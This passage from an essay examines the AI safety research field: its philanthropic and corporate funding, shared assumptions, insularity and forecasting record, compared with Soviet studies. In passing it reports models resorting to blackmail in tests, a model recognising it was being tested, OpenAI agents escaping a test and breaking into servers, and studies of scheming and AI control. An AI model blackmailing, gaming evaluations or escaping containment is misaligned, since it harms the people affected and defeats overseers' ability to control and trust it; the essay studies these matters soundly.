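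Counting by donor changes the result again. Moskovitz separately provided $29 million of the $63 million in SFF's main 2026 round. But Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organization directed more than $200 million across all its causes that year from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

Few people decide where the money goes. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient, estimates that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute twelve days after the first conversation. Requiring so few approvals lets good projects start quickly, but it leaves fewer people to notice a neglected subject.

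### Ties to the companies

Some of the main philanthropists also helped finance the companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who started SFF. A spokesperson said that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit last year to avoid profiting personally, but did not name the nonprofit. In October 2026 Coefficient announced that shares from its investments in AI companies would by default go to the Against Malaria Foundation. These steps reduce the financial motive to protect a company, though a donor may still feel loyal to one they helped build.

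Other funders have closer ties to AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the team responsible for the foundation's AI safety grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo Research among eleven recipients of more than $5 million from the industry body's fund. Apollo is now one of the evaluators working inside OpenAI.

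Anthropic's owners could soon have far more to give than all of these funders. The company filed to go public on 26 October 2026 and began trading on 19 November. Its seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that these pledges were worth $112 billion at the offering price of $83 a share. One percent of that each year would be about $1.1 billion, slightly more than Coefficient's plan for 2026. But the filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom.

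Two other pools of shares are also large. Anthropic has put 5 percent of its stock, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. About half of its employees take part in a programme in which the company matches the shares they donate, up to three for one. They have pledged an estimated $23 billion, though many cannot sell or donate most of their shares until next spring. It isn't clear how much of either pool will go to AI safety. Anthropic says the fund might pay, for example, to help workers affected by AI, and charities for global health and animal welfare also hope for donations.

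Anthropic's founders can give away most of their shares without giving up control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that a company formed by the founders has 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters. According to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), a founder could donate 98 percent of their shares and still help decide how that company votes. A separate trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects most of the board. A nonprofit might therefore receive money from someone who no longer has much to gain from Anthropic's profits but still helps run the lab.

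Nonprofits that expect these donations also have a reason to care about Anthropic's share price, which is a conflict of interest. When the price fell from about $95 to $87.64 within days of the launch, the estimated combined value of the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's matching shares fell from $156 billion to $144 billion. It is too early to know whether this conflict will affect anyone's research, because most of the money has not been paid out.

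### Topics, conclusions and newcomers

Funders influence which topics get money, and they say so openly. Project Tailwind, Coefficient's programme for founding new organisations, publishes a list of projects it wants and automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Coefficient also encouraged Epoch AI and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy models, to propose larger programmes. It is harder to know what these researchers would have worked on without the money.

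Bradleclerc argues more broadly that funding keeps AI safety researchers apart from AI ethics researchers, who mostly study present harms such as discrimination. A 2025 study by Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay within one of the two communities. Bradleclerc imagines a researcher who wants to use interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, to investigate racial bias. The project would fit neither the research directions that Open Philanthropy listed in 2025 nor the priorities of Humanity AI, a $500 million coalition of progressive foundations. This plausibly explains how a subject could go unfunded, but the researcher is hypothetical, and bradleclerc accepts that intellectual differences partly explain the divide. Humanity AI's money also cannot have created the divide, because the coalition began only two months before the study appeared.

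There is much less evidence that philanthropists affect published conclusions. In October 2026 SFF withdrew a grant recommendation because of public statements by the recipient that SFF called contrary to its values. Other recipients may now be more careful about what they say, but the statements SFF objected to were not research findings. The evidence about companies is more direct. A former OpenAI employee has described staff avoiding projects they didn't expect to pass the company's publication review. Nobody seems to have compared the findings of AI safety studies by funder, so any general effect on conclusions is still only suspected.

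Funders also help to decide who enters the field. BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers, had made 95 career transition grants by 1 November 2026, at an average of about $59,000. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025 and has since transferred its own career grants programme to BlueDot. Some recipients probably could not have changed careers without the money. It is unknown whether the funders favour people who already share their views about AI, because finding out would also require information about rejected applicants.

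### Does the field depend on Anthropic?

*Have we already lost*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2026, argues that AI safety researchers have come to depend too much on Anthropic. Its author estimates that in 2024 the company employed more of the field's talent than any other organisation, but less than half of the total, and that by 2026 it employed the majority. The author concludes that the field hardly exists independently of the company any more.

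The author doesn't think this is necessarily bad. Concentrating talent at Anthropic makes sense if the company can lead the industry and use its lead to develop AI more carefully. But if Anthropic is wrong about an important question, or if profit and status bias its judgement, much of the field would share the mistake.

The essay gives no headcount, and its estimate weights people by skill. If 40 researchers worked at Anthropic and 100 elsewhere, Anthropic would have the majority only if each of its researchers counted more than 2.5 times as much as one elsewhere. Someone who thinks the best people work at Anthropic will therefore find the claim easier to accept, whatever the headcount.

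One commenter called the conclusion an exaggeration, since many AI safety organisations have nothing to do with Anthropic. Another thought it was false for policy, forecasting and public opinion but fairly plausible for technical work. A third explained why technical researchers might depend on the companies even without working for them. Many worrying behaviours don't appear in small models, and companies don't publish everything, so an outsider may spend months on something a company has already found. The essay is one informed person's impression, written quickly and before much of Coefficient's expansion in 2026, which may have shifted the balance.

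### Money for critics and bad news from inside

Several funders have supported work that AI companies might prefer not to see. Coefficient recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood, whose chief scientist helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits for AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. These examples are evidence against the idea that philanthropists simply protect the industry, although only Tallinn's priorities would clearly restrict Anthropic as much as its rivals.

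Company researchers also publish bad news about their own products. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude, had resorted to blackmail in some tests. In 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised that it was being tested in 16 to 26 percent of benchmark transcripts, which casts doubt on how well such tests predict ordinary behaviour. But these results also fit Anthropic's long-held view that AI is dangerous and needs careful developers. A finding that Anthropic itself should stop developing AI would be a harder test of its researchers' independence. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, did accuse both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", but he did so in a message about resigning, according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026).

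The number of funders is growing too. Based on Manifund's figures, philanthropic money from outside Coefficient will rise from $157 million in 2025 to $852 million in 2026. More than a third of the increase comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which by 1 November had not published a list of its AI safety grants. Without the foundation, Coefficient's expected share in 2026 would be 62 percent instead of 54. Governments and donors such as Astralis bring in money from outside the industry, but part of the apparent diversification is money made from the companies that researchers study.

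### Funders who own the subject

The Air Force and the Ford Foundation funded research on the Soviet Union because they wanted to understand it. The Air Force had a bias, since a strong enemy helped to justify its budget, but it had no reason to hide Soviet weaknesses from itself. An AI company that pays for research on its own models can lose customers, investors or permission to release a product if the results are bad. There is only weak evidence that funding misled specialists on the Soviet Union, but this is little reassurance about AI safety research when the funder owns what the researchers study. Drug companies that sponsor trials of their own products are a closer comparison.

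Coefficient is more like the Ford Foundation, and the main danger it poses may also be a change in its priorities. When Ford's priorities changed in the late 1960s, some specialists on the Soviet Union turned to the Defense Department for money. If Coefficient's changed as sharply, many nonprofits would have to shrink or look elsewhere for money, and the donors with the most to give might be the founders and employees of AI companies.

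## What AI safety researchers study and believe

Specialists on the Soviet Union argued for decades about how its government worked, but both main camps assumed it would last. Such an assumption is hard to find by reading a field's debates, because people rarely defend what their opponents also accept. Counts of published papers can show which subjects researchers rarely study, and interviews and surveys can show what they believe but seldom write down.

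### What companies and universities publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI (models that produce text, images or code). The papers date from January 2020 to March 2025 and come from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of an AI model, Strauss and colleagues classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. They divided credit for joint papers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

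The companies devoted 16 percent of their research to safety, slightly more than the universities' 12 percent. They increasingly focused on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release. Universities did most of the influential work on ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to the risks of models in everyday use. The table gives some of their counts. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and a hallucination is a falsehood that a model presents as fact.

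| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and addiction | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

Companies wrote relatively little about misinformation and relatively much about the errors that paying customers notice. This fits the paper's argument that commercial incentives steer company research, although the numbers are so small that a few more papers would change the ratios. None of the papers covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, even though families had already sued one chatbot company over such cases.

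The paper found that only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers covered these high-risk subjects. Those are shares of all generative AI research, most of which has nothing to do with safety, so they don't show that 96 percent of company safety research leaves out real-world use. The search also missed any paper on these subjects that didn't contain its search terms.

The two figures are close, although companies have records of how people use their models that universities mostly lack. If missing data were the main reason for the gap in research, universities should have done clearly worse than companies, but they did slightly better. Both groups seem to have preferred other questions, much as academic economists neglected Soviet weapons production even though they had enough information to study it.

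The survey leaves out nonprofits and government institutes, which do a good deal of AI safety research. Its authors belong to the AI Disclosures Project, which has an interest in finding a gap that more disclosure would fill. They selected papers by searching for terms such as "language model" and "transformer", so the survey could not have shown whether anyone was studying the safety of other kinds of AI.

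Companies influence the field more than one would expect from the number of papers they publish. Other researchers cited the average company paper 78 times and the average university paper 22 times. A student looking for a research topic will therefore come across the topics companies chose more often than anyone else's.

### What safety researchers said in interviews

*Big Picture AI Safety* is based on interviews with 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024, when GPT-4 was the leading model. The interviewer looked for people with varied opinions and backgrounds, but everyone approached was at least partly persuaded that AI could threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations, was available.

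Seven respondents expected the first human-level AI to resemble the large language models of the time, with some changes, and four expected something quite different. Seven accepted, to varying degrees, that an AI with the wrong goals might seize control of the world, while two explicitly rejected this scenario. Four thought progress was likely to become extremely fast once AI could do AI research, and one thought this unlikely. The interviewer did not raise every subject with everyone, so the remaining respondents didn't necessarily disagree.

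The interviewer had expected more agreement and concluded that the field was more divided than outsiders might think. Many opinions in the field existed only "in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations". But several respondents agreed to be quoted by name, so those with unpopular doubts may still have kept some to themselves.

Daniel Filan, one of the respondents, thought the field might be repeating a mistake. Many people had expected general AI to look like AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, because it was the exciting breakthrough at the time. Filan suspected that they now expected general AI to look like a language model for the same reason.

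Two of the seven who focused on language models did so for a different reason. They thought these models were worth studying whether or not they would lead to human-level AI, because nobody can run experiments on a system that doesn't exist. This is sensible advice for one researcher, but if everyone follows it, researchers will learn a great deal about one kind of AI and almost nothing about the others. American scholars made a similar choice when they asked to work in Moscow and Leningrad, which had the best libraries.

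The interviews are almost three years old, and language models have improved greatly since then. The four doubters may have changed their minds, perhaps rightly.

### Safety researchers and their rivals in AI ethics

AI ethics researchers, who focus on present harms, have long been the safety researchers' main academic critics. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people from both communities and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. Of those surveyed, 32 did technical research, 26 studied how AI and society affect each other, 25 worked on governance and 10 worked on philosophical questions. About 71 percent were academics, so the survey provides little evidence about company staff.

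Respondents from different groups largely agreed on how serious several possible harms were, including the loss of human skills, biased decisions and human extinction. They disagreed more about how to gather evidence. Researchers who studied society rated methods involving human subjects 0.74 points more useful, on average, than methods without them. Technical researchers shared this preference, but it was 0.32 points smaller. They also collaborated least with other disciplines.

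All the groups wanted to do more research with human subjects. They most often blamed a lack of time, then a lack of money. One interviewee had planned a study of how people interact with AI that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000. Cost, rather than belief, may therefore explain part of the neglect of social questions. Pressure from senior colleagues also matters. One doctoral student described including social questions in work that still looked like ordinary AI research, because the student's adviser cared only about better benchmark scores.

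Bo and colleagues found most of their respondents through a conference meant to bring the two communities together, and people who avoid the other community would not have gone. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay within one community, but how striking that is depends on the sizes of the two communities. Pairing authors at random would keep 50 percent of collaborations within one community if the two were equal in size, and 82 percent if one had nine-tenths of the authors.

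Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas argue in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (2024) that the two sides of the quarrel agree on a lot. In their account, the main disagreement is about how likely AI is to escape human control. Both sides think that technology companies don't take their responsibilities seriously enough, and both want regulation. Both also seem to fear that design flaws in today's systems will be hard to remove later. This account is based on a reading of the two literatures rather than a survey, but it helps suggest where a shared blind spot might be.

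### Assumptions that rivals share

People may agree on something because it is true, so agreement is not evidence of error. Lipset and Bence asked whether the Soviet specialists' descriptions had allowed for what happened. The same question applies to the assumptions that safety and ethics researchers share.

Both communities focus mostly on a few large companies. Ethics researchers want these companies to answer for the harm they do, safety researchers want to test the companies' models, and Strauss and colleagues want access to company records. This focus is reasonable because those companies build the most capable models. Soviet specialists had equally good reasons to watch Moscow, but the republics did much to break up the country. If governments took over AI development, or if small groups could do serious damage with models that anyone can download, researchers who had focused on the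 large companies would have trouble noticing.

One respondent in *Big Picture AI Safety* considered the misuse of downloadable models a larger threat than carelessness at AI companies, which four others stressed. The interviewer had a standard question about what dangerous AI would look like, but none about who would build it.

Researchers also tend to treat the model as the source of the danger. Strauss and colleagues trace this idea to philosophers who worried about machines with goals of their own, and say that it spread from company research to universities. It makes testing a model before release seem the natural way to find problems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected the idea in a 2024 essay, "AI safety is not a model property". They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. The assumption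 has weakened since then. Apollo and METR now examine how companies monitor and use their models, as well as the models themselves.

The belief that dangerous AI will be a language model affects which safeguards researchers rely on. METR, for example, reads the unedited reasoning that models write before they answer. In an interview for *Big Picture AI Safety* in 2023 or early 2024, Ryan Greenblatt said that transformative AI might have to reason partly in some form other than language, as people do when they use intuition or mental images. If he is right, evaluators could lose one of their best sources of evidence. Almost none of the interviewees considered alternatives to neural networks, and three of the four who discussed the question thought human-level AI would most likely be a neural network.

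The belief that AI will soon transform the world is less widely shared. Many ethics researchers regard it as hype. *Big Picture AI Safety* quotes a survey of AI researchers whose median date for human-level AI was 2047, while forecasters on two prediction websites gave 2031 and 2032. Doubters publish freely, but in a different community from safety researchers. Safety researchers, their main funders and the heads of the leading companies decide what the field works on, and they mostly agree that the change is near.

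AI safety researchers who disagree about almost everything else share the focus on large companies. This makes it the closest of these assumptions to the belief among specialists in Soviet studies that the Soviet state would last.

### Is the field too closed?

Critics say safety researchers mostly talk to one another. Transformer describes a community concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area whose members often share funders, friends and homes. Many publish first on the forum LessWrong, where no editor or referee has to approve their work. When David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual machine-learning conferences, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me".

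Some blame this closeness for fashions in research. Many newcomers have taken up mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Specialists in language processing complained that the newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods.

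Another group of critics compared studies of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, with attempts about fifty years ago to teach language to apes. The ape researchers were too eager to see language in what their animals did. The critics feared that a small, overlapping set of authors, who already believed that powerful AI was near, might be as eager to see plots in what models do. Bristow and colleagues report a broader complaint from ethics researchers, who say that people from similar backgrounds and a few elite universities will overlook harms to others. According to Bo and colleagues, Shazeda Ahmed and other scholars say that AI safety researchers think alike and exclude other voices because of the field's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

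Defenders reply that the usual academic procedures are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Overworked computer science reviewers also increasingly leave peer review to ChatGPT. In a good discussion on LessWrong, commenters can find a mistake within a day.

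The field also criticises itself in public. Its critics include Hendrycks and Krueger, who are both AI safety researchers, and Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder. Respondents in *Big Picture AI Safety* listed insularity and a lack of independent thought among the movement's mistakes. Soviet specialists such as Alexander Dallin also criticised their field in print, but nobody changed its basic assumption.

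More peer review would probably help with the problem the ape comparison describes, because a sceptical referee can ask whether a model was really scheming or only following a strange instruction. It would help less with assumptions the referees share. Soviet studies had academic journals, but Randall Collins struggled to publish his forecast of the empire's break-up in one.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes stricter research standards for the field. He argues that safety research needs much stronger evidence than most AI research because it has to show what a system will never do, rather than what it can do. His eight principles would require researchers to register their hypotheses in advance, report failures, release code and data where that is safe, and have an independent team try to break any major safety claim. Researchers would also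 have to keep a running list of what they don't know. Reviewers would score each paper from 0 to 2 on each principle.

In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for signs of such habits. Nine discussed their limitations in some detail, four reported worst-case results, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. Navaie calls the lack of independent checks the strongest signal. Finding none in ten papers suggests that fewer than about 28 percent of alignment papers cite one. But a new paper can seldom cite an independent check, because other teams usually start work after they have read it. Counting later attempts to repeat each result would be a fairer test. Navaie also coded all ten papers alone, and plans a larger study with a second coder.

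The code would make individual results more reliable but would be less useful against a blind spot, since a team can repeat an experiment without asking whether it was the right one to run. Its calls for devil's advocates and for audits by people from other disciplines are most likely to help with blind spots.

### The opposite mistake

Specialists in Soviet studies expected continuity before the Soviet Union collapsed. AI safety researchers mostly expect upheaval, so they could make the opposite mistake. The best-known case that they are making it is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world while people remained in control of them. They expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades and think people can keep control of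 it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They later clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable.

Their argument depends on the difference between what AI can do and what organisations do with it. Narayanan gave an example in his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* in Seoul in July 2026. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators, but this did not work. The real gains came when they reorganised factories around the assembly line, which took 40 years and required new training and labour laws. He thinks a similar reorganisation around AI has hardly begun.

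Unreliability also slows adoption. Suppose two AI agents each succeed at 70 percent of their tasks. One always succeeds at the same 70 percent, and the other fails unpredictably three times in ten. A company can safely give the first agent the tasks it does well. If it gives the second agent ten tasks, the chance that all ten are done correctly is about 3 percent. Both agents usually get the same benchmark score. Narayanan's group tested models that three leading companies had released over roughly two years, and found that accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had gone up by only five or ten percentage points.

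If this view is right, a field that expects upheaval will put too little work into slow harms such as inequality, and may recommend emergency measures that cause harm themselves. *AI as Normal Technology* warns that drastic policies designed for superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want alignment to be one defence among several. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence.

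A safety researcher might argue that it is better to prepare for a catastrophe that never comes than to be unprepared for one that does. Some of the experts Philip Tetlock studied defended their overestimates of the Soviet Union in the same way. The argument works only if preparing does little harm when the catastrophe never comes. Funding more testing meets that condition better than a law that limits AI development to a few companies.

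### How the events of 2026 affect their view

In his keynote, Narayanan also said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries. That November, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, as saying that only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035. Narayanan's remark now looks much too pessimistic, at least for mathematics.

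Narayanan's broader argument has held up better. He had said that AI does best at tasks whose results a computer can check, and mathematical proof is the clearest example. Yudkowsky agrees, but thinks improving AI is also such a task. Narayanan accepts that this is true for goals such as speed and efficiency, but not for the creative side of research. In August 2026 he and Kapoor published two case studies under the title "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the estimate concerned well-specified tasks, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

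Events support Narayanan and Kapoor more clearly on adoption. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) argues that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". This is one newsletter's opinion, based on a talk to historians, but it is what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

The escape of OpenAI's agents from a test in July is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people can keep control without technical breakthroughs. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have agreed to worry once AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites, and once AI solved the great mathematical problems. He complains that people who once said so now ask for another sign. Aaronson is relying on memory, and no one recorded his colleagues' expectations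 at the time, whereas Brzezinski recorded those of his contributors in 1969. The complaint is also harder to apply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who say they have tried to make predictions that could prove them wrong.

Narayanan says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example because AI starts to improve itself. That condition is difficult to test in advance. Each year of normal adoption is good evidence about how organisations take up new tools, but weak evidence that no break is coming, just as each year the Soviet Union survived was weak evidence that it would not collapse.

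Slow adoption also limits AI's benefits more than it limits some of its dangers. Narayanan points out that even a superintelligent AI could not quickly cure cancer, because a new treatment needs clinical trials that can last 10 to 15 years. But an AI agent that breaks into another company's servers does not have to wait for hospitals, regulators or factory owners to change how they work.

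## What AI safety researchers have foreseen and missed so far

Shared assumptions do limited harm if a field's forecasts still come true. AI safety researchers have been making forecasts for about twenty years, but nobody can score most of them. A warning that AI may become dangerous can't be proven wrong, so it is weak evidence of foresight when something dangerous happens. A forecast is better evidence if it was written down beforehand, with a date and an account of how the event would happen.

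### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament had 169 participants and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Some participants were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, and the others were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about human survival to 2100. The institute wanted to know whether participants who disagreed could change each other's minds, and whether those who were accurate on the short-term questions tended to hold particular views on the long-term ones.

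By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI later achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
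| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. When each group's four probabilities are multiplied together, the experts gave the actual outcomes about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. But this treats the four questions as independent, when all of them depended on how fast the same kind of AI improved. If they are effectively a single question, the ratio is closer to three times.

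The participants underestimated progress in some technologies but overestimated it in hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which they expected to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024. It cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The experts Tetlock had studied earlier were also less accurate than simple rules.

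The institute's scores don't separate AI safety researchers from other domain experts, a group that could include both people who worry about AI and people who dismiss the worry. The tournament shows that experts underestimated AI progress less than superforecasters did, but it doesn't show how well safety researchers predicted it. The scores also don't show who is right about catastrophe, because accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

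### An expert panel overtaken by events

Since the summer of 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts about once a month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts who answered in August and September 2025: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Safety researchers could belong to any of these groups except perhaps the economists, so their forecasts cannot be scored separately.

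In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These problems are seven famous mathematical problems with a prize of $1 million each. About a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Mowshowitz reported followed in November.

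A forecast of a 60 percent chance by the end of 2040 implies about a 6 percent chance in 2026, if the chance is the same every year. An expert who expected the chance to grow as AI improved must have put 2026 even lower. The event's early arrival doesn't by itself make the forecast wrong.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and belongs to the LEAP panel, compares several sets of forecasts with what happened. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, followed by AI experts. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly.

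| Who | When | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves a major unsolved problem in mathematics around 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
| Todd | 2025 | 7% chance of this by December 2027 | September 2026 |
| Todd | 2025 | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
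| Superforecasters | Not stated | OpenAI and Anthropic have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was higher than most of the panel's. He and most other forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. His comparison relies heavily on benchmarks and revenue, on which AI did especially well, so it doesn't show that people underestimated AI's effects on everyday life.

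LEAP's experts have slightly raised their expectations of AI. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and the rise of humans is level 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

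The median expert also expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI strictly, as an AI that outperforms most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at an affordable price. It asked when more than half of the panel would agree that such an AI existed, so the answers are partly forecasts of other people's opinions. Readers had earlier pointed out that the institute's *Introducing LEAP* misdescribed answers to a similarly framed question, and the institute corrected the mistake.

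### Safety researchers who gave dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, made the best-known dated forecasts by a safety researcher. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a year-by-year story called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that most of the story's technical forecasts came true. Kokotajlo expected text predictors to become chatbots, then models that wrote notes to themselves, and then agents that worked in teams. He expected 2026 to be the age of the AI assistant.

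Kokotajlo's forecasts about politics and culture did much worse than his technical ones. He expected a surge of AI propaganda, an internet divided along ideological lines, and AI that was good at changing people's political views. He has said that he was probably just wrong about the last of these. Nardo thinks the technical forecasts did better because technical progress has followed fairly steady trends that a forecaster could extend, while forecasters have no such trend for predicting how voters will react to AI or whether the United States and China will negotiate.

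Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published a more aggressive scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable questions had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a change they expected to take six months would take about nine. For example, they had predicted a score of 85 percent on a programming benchmark by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5 percent. By July 2026 they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 percent.

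That autumn they found that they had made the opposite mistake. They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, with AI responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and called such an acceleration "very unexpected". In August Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the others, had given a 50 percent chance that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers before 2029. Now the whole team thought it would probably happen in 2027.

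The change depends heavily on a single uncertain estimate. The same calculation (2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.7) would turn METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times into a range of about 1.2 to 2.4 times for AI's share. Still, the team published both their overestimate and their underestimate, which few Soviet specialists did.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is also relevant to the events of July 2026. It reviews a survey in which people forecast AI's benchmark scores for 2025. The median respondent expected 40 percent on FrontierMath, and the best model got 40.7 percent. The main miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the respondents also underestimated revenue and overestimated public attention to AI.

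These forecasters are not a fair sample of AI safety researchers. People remember Kokotajlo's 2021 story because so much of it came true, just as Lipset and Bence chose their successful Soviet forecasters after 1991. Nobody has counted the safety researchers who made equally detailed forecasts in 2021 and were wrong.

### Were the worriers right early?

In 2026 Dylan Matthews, a former journalist, made the case for the field and wrote that he had been plainly wrong about it in 2015. That year he had attended a conference of effective altruists, expecting to hear mostly about malaria nets and farm animals, but AI dominated the discussion. He then argued in Vox that a technology that didn't exist was distracting a movement capable of helping the world's poorest people.

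Three of the people Matthews met in 2015 were Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who now shapes the personality of its Claude model; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded Redwood Research. Matthews had assumed that if AI were so important, more computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. He now thinks these groups were worse at predicting than he had supposed, or had less reason to try, and he has much more trust in the community that worried about AI.

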